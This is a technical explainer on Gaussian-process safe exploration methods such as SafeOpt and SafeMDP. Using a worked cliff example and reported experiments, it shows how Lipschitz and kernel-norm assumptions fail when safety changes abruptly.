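# Gaussian-process safe exploration when safety changes abruptly: cliffs, crashes and pedestrians

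## How Gaussian-process safe exploration judges a state it has not visited

Gaussian-process safe exploration is a family of methods that a learning robot uses to decide where it can safely go when it can measure safety only at its current location. The robot starts on ground its operators know is safe, takes measurements there, fits a statistical model to them, and enters a new place only if that place is safe with high probability according to the model. Much of the later work builds on two algorithms from 2015 and 2016. Researchers have tried these methods on quadrotors, simulated Mars rovers, and data from the electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords.

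A robot in one cell of a gridded floor can measure the tilt of the ground under its wheels but nothing about the cell ahead, so it must judge the next cell from the readings it already has. The methods use a *safety function* r, which assigns a number r(s) to every state s. Here a state is a cell; in other applications it is a setting of a controller. A state is safe if r(s) is at or above a threshold h. The designer chooses the function. To keep a robot clear of an obstacle, for example, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggest using the smallest distance to the obstacle along the robot's path. Each measurement returns r(s) plus some noise. The states known to be safe at the start form the *safe seed*, S₀, which the methods need so that they can take the first reading safely.

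### From readings to an interval

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability model over functions. Before any data come in, the values of r at all the states are jointly normal random variables, usually with mean zero, and a *kernel* k(s, s′) gives the covariance between the values at two states. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(s, s′) = exp(−d(s, s′)² / 2λ²),

where d is distance and λ is the *lengthscale*, the distance over which the correlation fades. At one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14 and at three 0.01. Another popular family, the Matérn kernels, has a further parameter ν for roughness: the smaller ν is, the more jagged the functions that the model expects.

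After t readings, the model's prediction for any state s and the variance of that prediction are

μₜ(s) = kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(s).

Here yₜ is the column of readings, kₜ(s) is the column of covariances between s and each measured state, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured states, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The *confidence interval* at s is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation σₜ(s).

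Suppose the kernel is squared exponential, the noise variance is 0.01, the safety threshold is 0, and the robot has taken a single reading of 2. A cell counts as safe if the prediction minus two standard deviations is above the threshold. Half a lengthscale from the reading, the model predicts 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the lower bound is 0.79 and the cell counts as safe. A full lengthscale away, the prediction is still well above the threshold at 1.20, but the standard deviation is 0.80, so the lower bound is −0.39 and the cell does not count as safe. Three lengthscales away, the prediction is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost the same as the model's prior.

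The formula for the variance does not include the readings yₜ, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the width of the interval at the next cell depends on where the robot has measured and not on what it found there. The interval is therefore equally narrow whether the next cell is more of the same floor or a stairwell. Any protection against the stairwell has to come from the kernel, the multiplier and the other assumptions, all of which the designer fixes beforehand.

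### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt. They designed it for problems in which any setting can follow any other, such as choosing the electrode pattern for the next stimulation of a spinal cord, and in which the quantity to maximise is also the one that must stay above h. At round t the algorithm computes, for every state,

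Qₜ(s) = μₜ₋₁(s) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(s),

where βₜ sets the width. It then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for the same state. The result can narrow but never widen. Its two ends are the lower bound lₜ(s) and the upper bound uₜ(s), and for a state in the safe seed the lower bound starts at h.

To pass from measured states to unmeasured ones, SafeOpt uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much r can change per unit of distance: |r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L d(s, s′) for every pair of states. A state s joins the *certified safe set* if some state s′ already in that set satisfies

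lₜ(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The algorithm takes the lower bound at s′, lₜ(s′), subtracts the largest drop that L allows between s′ and s, and certifies s as safe if the result is at or above the threshold h. Each certified state s′ therefore has a safe radius of (lₜ(s′) − h)/L. If the lower bound is 1.5 above the threshold and L is 1 per metre, everything within 1.5 metres is safe. If L is 3 per metre, the radius shrinks to half a metre, and on a grid with one-metre cells the algorithm certifies no neighbours of s′. The rule does not use the GP's own prediction for s, only its lower bound at s′, the distance between the two states, and L.

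SafeOpt next measures a state from one of two groups of certified states. *Expanders* are those where a reading as high as the upper bound uₜ would bring at least one new state into the set. *Potential maximizers* are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound so far, so the optimum may lie there. SafeOpt samples the state with the widest interval across both groups. Repeated readings raise the lower bounds, which enlarges the radii and brings in new states with radii of their own.

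Even a perfect version of this procedure can reach only settings that a chain of such steps connects to the seed. If the best setting lies in a separate safe region surrounded by unsafe settings, SafeOpt will not find it. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this limitation by requiring a more informative seed. The algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) replaces parts of SafeOpt to save computation, but it still certifies safety by applying Lipschitz continuity to nested intervals.

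### SafeMDP and the way back

A robot on a floor cannot move directly from one cell to every other cell. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted SafeOpt to this restriction in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* and called the result SafeMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a rule for where each action leads. In SafeMDP, the set of states is finite, the rule is deterministic and known in advance, and only the safety function is unknown.

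SafeMDP applies the same Lipschitz rule and adds two requirements. The robot must be able to reach the new state in one action from the set it has already certified (*reachability*). There must also be a path, of any length, that passes only through states satisfying the Lipschitz rule and leads from the new state back to that set (*returnability*). Returnability keeps the robot out of places that are safe to occupy but impossible to leave safely, such as the floor of a crater with steep walls. In Turchetta and colleagues' rover test, a version without it soon got stuck. The seed must satisfy the same conditions, but a single safe state with an action that leads back to itself is enough.

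From there the procedure is close to SafeOpt's. The goal is to map the safe region rather than maximise a reward, so the algorithm ignores potential maximizers and picks the expander with the widest interval. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest safe path to it, drives the robot along that path, takes a reading and updates the GP. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. If safety depends on the action as well as the state (a slope may be safe to descend but too steep to climb), the designer adds an artificial state for each action and runs the same algorithm on the enlarged map.

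### The safety theorem

Turchetta and colleagues prove the following. Suppose that r has Lipschitz constant L, that its irregularity as measured by the kernel stays within a bound B, that the noise averages zero given the past and never exceeds σ, and that the seed is safe and connected. Set the width of the intervals by

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on every path that SafeMDP takes satisfies r(s) ≥ h. The theorem also guarantees that after a finite number of readings, which grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε², the certified set contains every state one could safely reach knowing r to accuracy ε, and only states one could safely reach knowing r exactly.

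In the formula, t is the number of measurements, δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts, and the logarithm is natural. The quantity γₜ is the *maximum information gain*, the most information that t noisy readings could give about r. It is the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/σ²) over all choices of t states to measure, where K is the covariance table for those states. Both algorithms take the formula for βₜ from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which shows that γₜ grows only as a power of log t for the squared exponential kernel and faster for Matérn kernels. A model that allows r to vary more sharply needs wider intervals and more readings.

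B takes longer to explain. Every kernel defines a family of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), made up of weighted sums of kernel bumps, Σ αᵢ k(·, sᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ). A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A function that drops sharply between neighbouring states needs large bumps of opposite sign side by side, and the norm climbs quickly. For a kernel with k(s, s) = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a floor under it:

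|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ ‖r‖ √(2 − 2k(s, s′)).

For the squared exponential kernel the square root is at most d(s, s′)/λ. So a function that drops by 2 within a tenth of a lengthscale has a norm of at least 20. In SafeOpt and SafeMDP, B limits the *squared* norm, so here it would have to be at least 400. (Several later papers write B for a limit on the norm itself, and β for what is √β here.)

The multiplier √βₜ is very large. With a norm of 1, noise bounded by 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 136 at t = 1, so the interval extends 136 standard deviations each way. A function of norm 1 under this kernel always stays between −1 and 1, yet after one reading the interval at the measured cell would still extend more than 13 units each way. The safety guarantee holds, but the result is *frozen exploration*, in which the algorithm certifies nothing new and the robot stays in its seed.

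Much of that width is an artefact of the proof. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point to a sharper bound that follows from a 2012 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. When the noise bound equals σ, its multiplier is

‖r‖ + √(2 ln(det(I + Kₜ/σ²)/δ)),

and in the same example it comes to 4.9 after one reading. But it was not what people used. To the knowledge of Fiedler and colleagues, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its relatives replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4, and so gave up the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues themselves set βₜ = 2 in their experiment, on the argument that this aims at safety in each step and not jointly over all of them.

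### Which assumption does which job

The seed gives the robot safe states to start from. Without the norm bound B and the noise bound, lₜ(s′) may lie above the true value, and the Lipschitz rule then starts from a value that is too high. L lets the robot judge states it has not visited, and known, deterministic movement guarantees it a way back. The finite set of states and the shrinking of the intervals matter only for the exploration half of the theorem, so if those assumptions fail, the robot wastes time but stays safe.

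The "high probability" in the theorem refers only to measurement noise. The safety function is fixed but unknown, and δ bounds the chance that misleading readings produce confidence intervals that do not contain it. The theorem does not cover a robot that drives over an edge steeper than L or B allows, so this failure is not part of the 5 per cent chance of error.

Many implementations leave L out. Sui and colleagues noted that one can certify a state when its own lower bound is at or above h, which amounts to setting L to infinity in their modified rule. Turchetta and colleagues did this in their rover test, keeping L only for picking expanders. Information-theoretic safe exploration, a line of work that began with *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, removes L altogether. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024)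 call L difficult to tune. They certify the states where μ − βσ is at or above the threshold, plus all those that qualified earlier, and next measure where they expect to learn most about whether uncertain states are safe. They also prove safety with high probability, but the proof still needs a finite norm and a multiplier that contains it, so the smoothness assumption is now entirely in the kernel and B.

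I would not call that an improvement in safety as such, since B is the harder number to know.

Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and conclude that, outside trivial cases, nobody can currently derive a numerical bound on it from realistic knowledge of a system. Guessing a very large bound B doesn't help, because it stops exploration. L is easier to interpret. It is the steepest slope, which an engineer may know from the physics. But L has to come from outside knowledge, because estimating it from data requires measurements that must already be safe.

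LoSBO therefore drops B from the safety rule. If a reading y at s′ can be wrong by at most E, then y − E − L d(s, s′) ≥ h is enough to certify s as safe. LoSBO uses the GP only to choose where to measure, so a bad kernel can slow exploration but cannot cause an accident. If L and E are right, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

The inequality above also gives an L from B, but *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes this worst-case constant as typically too large to allow expansion. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses a tighter L, where one is available independently, to enlarge the set that the GP alone would certify.

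### Five things that go by the name "non-smooth"

A kink is a place where the slope changes abruptly but the value does not, such as the foot of a ramp. The Lipschitz rule still works across a kink, because L limits the slope, not the change of slope. Whether the intervals remain valid depends on the kernel. Functions in the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, so on a continuous domain a function with a kink has no finite norm in that space. The roughest common Matérn kernel, exp(−d/λ), has a kink at d = 0, so its RKHS includes functions with kinks. The theorem therefore covers kinks if the kernel is suitable and B is valid.

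The theorem also covers steep slopes as long as L and B are large enough, but both numbers apply everywhere. One steep bank in a corner of the map shrinks the safe radius around every cell, including those on flat ground far away, so an L large enough for the bank will probably stop the robot from exploring. A smaller L that suits the flat ground lets the robot move, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the bank.

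If r jumps from one value to another across a line, it has no Lipschitz constant on continuous ground, because the same drop happens over ever shorter distances. For the same reason, it has no finite norm under a continuous kernel. Fiedler and colleagues show that their rule also works with any limit on the drop that shrinks continuously to zero as the distance does. This is a much weaker requirement than a Lipschitz constant, but it still excludes a jump. Turchetta and colleagues write that guaranteeing safety with no prior knowledge "is an impossible task (e.g., if the safety feature is discontinuous)".

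On a grid with finitely many cells, every function has some Lipschitz constant, and Sui and colleagues point out in a footnote that its norm is also finite if the kernel is rich enough. A cliff between two cells is then formally just a very steep slope. The theorem applies if the Lipschitz constant L and the norm bound B are large enough for the cliff, and a finer grid requires larger values. The problem arises when someone has chosen L and B to suit the ground before the cliff, a case the next section works through.

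Some systems give only a yes or no, such as whether the robot fell. We can score safe states 1 and unsafe states 0, and set the threshold at ½. If a safe cell and an unsafe one are neighbours at distance d, then L must be at least 1/d. To certify a neighbour at that distance, the Lipschitz rule then needs a lower bound of at least 1.5 on the safe cell's score, but no state scores above 1. So with a valid L the algorithm never certifies a neighbouring cell, however many readings it takes. The theorem still allows such a function on a grid, but the robot stays where it is. With a smaller L the algorithm can expand, but every reading up to the edge is 1, so the readings give no warning of the edge.

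The theorem does not cover safety that changes over time, whether abruptly or slowly, because it assumes that the safety function depends only on the state. The index t counts measurements, not elapsed time, and a measurement from an hour ago weighs as much as one from a second ago. Because the algorithm intersects its intervals, a state that once had a high lower bound keeps it. If a person steps into a cell that the robot certified earlier, SafeOpt and SafeMDP will not withdraw the certificate, whatever the values of L and B. Covering changes over time requires a model that includes time as an input.

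## A cliff on a row of cells, worked in numbers

In this invented example, a robot moves along a row of cells spaced one metre apart and numbered from 0 at the left end. The safety function is +1 in cells 0 to 5 and −1 in every cell from 6 on, and the threshold is 0. The robot starts in cell 0, moves one cell at a time, and falls if it enters cell 6. The numbers come from the formulas in the previous section, and readings are exact unless noise is mentioned.

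### The Lipschitz rule

Suppose the designer sets L = 0.2 per cell, based on gently rolling ground elsewhere. Let the lower bound at cell 5 be 0.9, slightly below the true value. The safe radius is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 cells, so SafeOpt certifies cells 6, 7, 8 and 9, all of which are fatal. Under SafeMDP the robot goes to cell 6 first and falls there. Returnability doesn't prevent this, because cell 5 is adjacent and already certified, so there is a way back in the model.

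The true value drops by 2 between cells 5 and 6, so the smallest valid constant is L = 2. Certifying a neighbour now requires a lower bound of at least 2, but no cell has a value above 1. The algorithm therefore certifies nothing on the row, as with a yes/no score. A robot in cell 0 is never allowed to enter cell 1, even though the edge is more than five metres away.

No L in between helps. The robot freezes for every L above 1, including the values between 1 and 2 that are too small to be valid, and goes off the cliff for every L up to 0.9. The rule compares L with the margin in the robot's current cell (the height of the lower bound above the threshold), and that margin is the same in cell 2 as in cell 5.

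The depth of the drop hardly matters. If a safe cell with margin m has an unsafe neighbour at distance d, the drop between them is larger than m, so any valid L satisfies L·d > m. A cell needs a margin of at least L·d to certify a neighbour at distance d, so only cells with a larger margin than the cell at the edge can certify anything at that distance. If the ground is equally safe all the way to the edge, no cell can do so, whether the value beyond the edge is −1 or −0.01. The designer then has to choose between a valid L, which stops exploration, and a smaller L, which may cause an accident.

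The dilemma disappears if safety declines gradually on the way to the edge. Let the values in cells 0 to 5 be 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and let cell 6 have −0.5. Now L = 1 is valid. Cell 4's margin of 1.5 is enough to certify cell 5, but cell 5's margin of 0.5 is too small to certify cell 6. The robot therefore visits every safe cell and stops at cell 5 without measuring an unsafe one.

Even a sudden drop is manageable if the margin shrinks early enough. Suppose the margin is 3 in cells 0 to 3, 2 in cell 4, 1 in cell 5 and −1 in cell 6, so that the steepest drop is again 2. The cells with a margin of 3 certify their neighbours, so the robot reaches cell 4. Because the margin there is 2, even the smallest measurement error stops the robot from certifying cell 5, the one safe cell it loses. Turchetta and colleagues justify their smoothness assumption by saying that similar states have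 similar safety values in many practical problems. The Lipschitz rule is useful only if the margin inside the safe region is also large compared with the steepest drop at its border.

### The Gaussian process on its own

The variants that leave L out certify a state from its own confidence interval. Take the squared exponential kernel with a variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 3 cells, and readings of +1 at cells 4 and 5. The correlation between neighbours is a = exp(−1/18) = 0.946, and between cells two apart it is b = exp(−4/18) = 0.801. For cell 6 the general formulas reduce to

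μ = (a + b)/(1 + a) = 0.90

σ² = (1 − a²)(1 − a⁴) = 0.105 × 0.199 = 0.021, so σ = 0.145.

With a multiplier of 2, the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.19, and the algorithm certifies cell 6 as safe. The true value, −1, lies about 13 standard deviations below the prediction. The multiplier would have had to exceed 6.2, well above the usual rules of thumb, to keep the robot out of the cell.

With a lengthscale of 1, the prediction for cell 6 is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.74. The lower bound is −1.02, so the algorithm does not certify cell 6 and the robot does not fall. But this kernel is *stationary*, meaning it depends only on the distance between two cells. Given readings of +1 at cells 1 and 2, the prediction for cell 3 is therefore exactly the same, and the algorithm does not certify that cell either. With two readings and a multiplier of 2, the robot freezes if the lengthscale is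 below about 1.7 cells and falls if it is above that.

Further readings from the flat ground make the fall more certain. If the robot has read all six safe cells and the lengthscale is 3, the prediction for cell 6 rises to 0.988 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.021. The truth is now 95 standard deviations away, and the multiplier would have to exceed 47 to prevent the accident. The readings don't justify this confidence, because they would be the same whether the flat ground went on for ever or ended one cell further on. The interval narrows because a function as smooth as the kernel assumes can deviate little from the trend of six closely spaced readings within one cell, whatever their values.

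A pessimistic prior mean would help little on the row of cells, even though a Gaussian process returns to its mean far from the data. With a prior mean of −1, which treats every unvisited cell as fatal, the readings at cells 4 and 5 still give cell 6 a prediction of 0.80 and a lower bound of 0.51. The mean would have to be below −5.9 to exclude cell 6, and it would then exclude the safe cells too. Few people use a pessimistic mean. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, found a mean other than zero or a constant in only three of 110 papers with hardware experiments.

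### The norm of a step

The safety theorem excludes these accidents because it requires a bound B on the norm (not the squared norm) of the safety function. The smallest norm of any function that takes the values v at a given set of cells is √(vᵀK⁻¹v), where K is the table of covariances between those cells. At lengthscale 3, a function that takes the values +1, +1 and +1 in cells 4, 5 and 6 needs a norm of at least 1.2, while one that takes the values +1, +1 and −1 needs at least 13.1.

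It is no coincidence that this number matches the 13 standard deviations. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the standard deviation at a point equals the largest error the prediction can make there if the function has norm 1. An error of 13 standard deviations therefore requires a norm of at least 13. It also follows that, with exact readings, the interval μ ± Bσ contains the true value whenever B is at least the norm. With B = 13.15, the interval at cell 6 runs from about −1.01 to 2.80. This interval contains the true value, and the algorithm does not certify the cell.

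However, 13.1 covers only three cells. A function that matches all of cells 0 to 6 needs a norm of about 95, and one that also passes through −1 at cell 7 needs about 509. Each additional flat cell raises the norm required, because the function has to leave one level and settle on another far more abruptly than low-norm functions do under this kernel.

A valid B also freezes the robot, whatever the particular numbers. Suppose the robot has taken readings in some of the cells up to cell 2 and is considering cell 3. Shift the readings and the cell under consideration three cells to the right. The readings now lie in cells up to 5, where the value is still +1, and the robot is considering cell 6. The values read and the distances are unchanged, so a stationary kernel gives cell 6 the same interval it gave cell 3. Because B is valid, that interval must contain the true value at cell 6, which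 is −1. The lower bound at cell 3 is therefore −1 or less, and the algorithm does not certify it. The same argument works for every other safe cell ahead of the readings, and for every stationary kernel.

On a finer map, the step requires an even larger norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the previous section, the norm is at least the size of the jump divided by √(2 − 2k). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls this divisor the kernel metric, and it measures the distance between two cells. At lengthscale 3, neighbouring cells are 0.329 apart in this metric, so a drop from +1 to −1 between them requires a norm of at least 6.1, or 37 when squared.

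Halving the spacing to half a metre raises the squared norm to about 145, and at a quarter of a metre it is 577. It grows roughly as 36/d², where d is the spacing in metres. A bound that holds on the coarser map may therefore fail on a finer map of the same cliff.

Continuous ground has no smallest spacing, so no finite B is large enough to allow a cliff there. The probability model also excludes the cliff. Kanagawa and colleagues note that a function drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel is infinitely differentiable with probability one, so a cliff has a prior probability of zero, and no number of readings can raise it.

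### Estimating the constants from flat readings

If nobody knows L or B, the designer may want to estimate them from the robot's existing data. All the readings on the row so far are +1, so the steepest slope between them is 0, and multiplying it by a safety factor still gives 0. Noise makes the estimate positive, but the estimate is still unrelated to the cliff. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05, neighbouring readings can differ by up to 0.1. Doubling this for caution gives L = 0.2, the value that certified four fatal cells as safe earlier.

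The estimate of B fails in the same way. The smoothest function through the six readings has a norm of 1.4, but any function that matches the true values on cells 0 to 6 has a norm of at least 95. To keep the robot out of cell 6, the designer would have to multiply the estimate by more than 33, and would have no basis in the readings for choosing such a factor. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the general numerical methods for estimating the norm give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

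Fitting the lengthscale to the readings makes the problem worse. According to the 2026 review, Bayesian optimisation commonly does this by maximising the likelihood of the readings. With the squared exponential kernel, the six flat readings are about 68,000 times more likely under a lengthscale of 3, which sends the robot over the edge, than under a lengthscale of 1, which does not. With exact readings, the likelihood keeps growing as the lengthscale increases. The review reports that many studies of safe optimisation fix the lengthscale beforehand for such reasons, but that how to choose one for an unknown function is not always clear.

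In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate an upper bound on the norm with a statistical guarantee. In their experiments, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. It sorts them by norm and takes a value near the top of the list, allowing for a chosen probability of error. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which the algorithm uses only if it is higher. The guarantee assumes that the norms of the true function and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

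Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function. They tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too low for two, well within the 10 per cent they had allowed. But those functions were sums of kernel bumps at random positions, like the random functions used to make the estimate, so the assumption was close to true by design. On the row of cells, the readings don't limit how abruptly the function may change after cell 5. Whether the estimate reaches 95 depends on how large the designer allows the random bumps to be.

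Their second idea helps more with the freeze. They note that a function is likely to be least smooth in unsafe areas, and give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. The system returns to rest if the constant is 0.9999, but its state grows without bound if the constant is 1.0001. They therefore also estimate the norm separately in small regions around the samples. The norm is only 1.4 on cells 0 to 4, so a correct local bound lets the robot explore there. On cells 4 to 6 it is 13.1, and a correct bound stops the robot. Correct local bounds would resolve the dilemma, but the most important one is for the region that contains the edge, where all the readings come from the flat side.

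### Rougher kernels

The squared exponential kernel is an extreme choice, so it is worth comparing with a Matérn kernel. The table gives the prediction for cell 6 from readings of +1 at cells 4 and 5, with a multiplier of 2.

| Kernel | Lengthscale | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 3 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.61 | falls |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.02 | falls |
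| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.68 | frozen |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −1.02 | frozen |

According to the review, the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a short lengthscale is the most common choice in safe optimisation. With a lengthscale of 3 cells, this kernel barely certifies cell 6, and with a slightly shorter one the robot freezes instead.

The roughest kernel in the table, exp(−d/λ), has two advantages. With exact readings along a line, only the nearest reading on each side affects its prediction, so a long flat approach does not build up false confidence. The standard deviation at cell 6 is 0.70 after two readings and still 0.70 after six. The kernel also allows a function to fit the cliff with a much smaller norm. Matching cells 0 to 6 needs a norm of 2.8, compared with 95 for the squared exponential kernel, so a designer who guesses B generously is much more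 likely to be right.

But the kernel is stationary, so a valid B still keeps the robot from moving. With a multiplier of 2, the robot starts to move only when the lengthscale reaches about 9 cells, and then it walks over the edge.

A rougher kernel also rules out a true jump on a continuous domain. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, on a line, this kernel's space contains only functions with a square-integrable slope (in a generalised sense that permits kinks), which a step does not have. As the spacing halves, the squared norm for a drop from +1 to −1 rises from 7.1 to 13.0 to 25.0. It roughly doubles each time, while the squared exponential kernel's quadruples, but it still grows without limit.

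Choosing among these kernels requires knowing how rough the safety function is, including beyond the edge. The review found that studies comparing the two families on controller tuning gave ambiguous results. Those studies measured optimisation performance, so even clear results would not have settled which family is safer.

### Kernels with a boundary built in

The freeze under a valid B depends on the kernel being stationary. A *non-stationary* kernel also depends on where the two states are, so it can describe ground that is smooth in one place and broken in another. According to the review, most work uses stationary kernels, though non-stationary ones have shown promising results in optimisation.

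The simplest version for a cliff is a *changepoint kernel*. It uses the squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 3 for two cells on the same side of a boundary, and sets the covariance to zero for two cells on opposite sides. If the designer puts the boundary between cells 5 and 6, the norm of the safety function on cells 0 to 6 falls to 1.73. With B set to that value, a single reading at cell 0 gives a lower bound of 0.38 at cell 1, so the robot moves on, and it continues this way to cell 5. It stops there because the model has no relevant readings for cell 6, where the interval is 0 ± 1.73. The robot has then explored all the safe ground, and its intervals were correct throughout.

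It has done so because the designer gave the model the cliff's location. If the boundary is one cell too far right, the robot walks into cell 6 with a lower bound of about 0.95. If the boundary is two cells too far left, the robot stops at cell 3 and leaves two safe cells unexplored.

The flat readings in cells 0 to 5 can't help the robot learn how far past cell 5 the boundary is, because they are equally probable for every boundary position to the right of that cell. The model's prediction for the next step therefore comes entirely from the designer's assumptions.

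Suppose the designer assumes that a boundary lies between any two neighbouring cells with probability 1 per cent, and that the ground beyond it is unsafe half the time. Each step onto new ground then carries a risk of about 0.5 per cent, however many flat cells the robot has crossed. Over 100 steps, the chance of a fall is 39 per cent. This model represents the risk of a cliff, which a stationary kernel with a long lengthscale does not. But the robot's safety depends on the assumed rate, and the designer needs a survey of similar terrain to know it.

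### Distance to the edge

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig suggested using the distance to an obstacle as the safety function, and this works on the row of cells. The edge lies halfway between cells 5 and 6. The distance from the centre of each cell to the edge is 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in cells 0 to 5, and −0.5 in cell 6 if distances past the edge are negative. These are the declining values from the Lipschitz example, so the robot with L = 1 reaches cell 5 and stops.

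L = 1 is also valid for a cliff of any height or shape. A robot that moves one metre cannot change its distance to a fixed edge by more than one metre, so nobody has to estimate the constant from the terrain.

The Gaussian process also benefits, even with the same squared exponential kernel and lengthscale of 3 that sent the robot over the edge before. It predicts 0.45 for cell 5 from readings of 2.5 and 1.5 at cells 3 and 4. The standard deviation is 0.145, so the lower bound is 0.16 and the algorithm certifies the cell. It then predicts −0.45 for cell 6 from readings of 1.5 and 0.5 at cells 4 and 5. The true value is −0.5, and the algorithm does not certify the cell. The ground, cells and kernel are unchanged, but a reading at cell 4 now carries information about cell 6.

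A robot that senses only the ground under its wheels cannot measure the 1.5 at cell 4. It needs a map or a forward-looking sensor, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an edge. The sensor's range can be short. If it reports at most 3 metres, the readings on the flat are all 3, but L = 1 is still valid and the margin of 3 is large enough for the robot to move.

A missed detection makes the readings drop abruptly again. Suppose the sensor does not detect the edge until the robot is in cell 5. The reading then falls from 3 at cell 4 to 0.5 at cell 5, a larger drop than L = 1 allows. The reading at cell 4 has already certified everything within three metres, including cell 6. SafeOpt and SafeMDP do not withdraw certificates, so cell 6 stays certified even after the sensor detects the edge.

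Distance is harder to use when the state is a controller setting. The distance from one setting to the nearest one that makes the robot crash is well defined, but no sensor measures it, and computing it would require already knowing which settings cause crashes. A designer can instead look for a quantity that worsens gradually before a crash, such as how far the robot sways. The 2026 review warns that designing a measure that stays smooth at the border between successful and crashed trials may take substantial expert knowledge.

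Smoothing a yes/no score mathematically is much easier, but it does less. To make the score differentiable for the optimiser, *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) replaces a feasibility score that jumps from 0 to 1 with one that is 0 outside the feasible region and rises smoothly inside it, over a user-chosen width. The formula needs a numerical output to compare with known limits, and where such an output exists, it can serve directly as the safety function. If the robot records only whether it fell, the method has nothing to smooth until the robot falls.

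## Experiments with a smoothness bound set too low

The cliff on the row of cells is an extreme case, because its norm is dozens of times larger than one would guess from the flat readings. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues tested much smaller errors, using safety functions without cliffs and an assumed bound that was too low by a factor of four or five. SafeOpt still tried unsafe settings, and on the worst function it did so in more than a quarter of its runs.

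### A fixed multiplier is a bound on the norm

The tests used random functions on the interval from −2 to 2. Fiedler and colleagues built each function by adding some members of an orthonormal basis of the squared exponential kernel's space (a set of standard functions that can be combined to make all the others), with random weights and a total norm of 10. The model then used the same kernel and lengthscale as the functions, an advantage that a real robot doesn't have.

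In the sharper bound from the 2012 thesis, the multiplier is the norm plus a positive noise term. A designer who fixes the multiplier at 2, as many have done, therefore assumes a norm below 2.

The first experiment checked only whether the intervals were valid. For each of 100 functions, Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, taken at random points between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 2, the function left its interval somewhere in the tested range, −2 to 2, in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average, so the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The average probably overstates the risk close to the readings, because three quarters of the tested range had no readings. Far from the data, the interval is 0 ± 2, but a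 function of norm 10 can reach 10.

The second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. The threshold was the function's mean minus a fifth of its standard deviation, so every function had safe and unsafe parts. L was 1.1 times the true function's steepest slope, so the Lipschitz rule was valid and only the multiplier was wrong. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs violated the threshold, while the average across functions was about 4 per cent. The worst function matters because the safety theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ on every function that meets its assumptions, not just on average.

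### What a valid bound costs

Real-β-SafeOpt is SafeOpt with the multiplier recomputed from the sharper bound after every reading. It requires a valid upper bound B on the function's norm and a limit on the spread of the noise. Fiedler and colleagues tested it with δ set to 0.01 on functions with a true norm of 10. With B set to 10, it had no violations. With B set to 2.5, the worst function had 1,338 violations in 10,000 runs, compared with the 100 that δ = 0.01 allows.

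The table gives their results as percentages, for 100 functions with 10,000 runs each. Runs that never started are cases of frozen exploration. Performance is how far the final recommended setting lies above the threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| Algorithm | Never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
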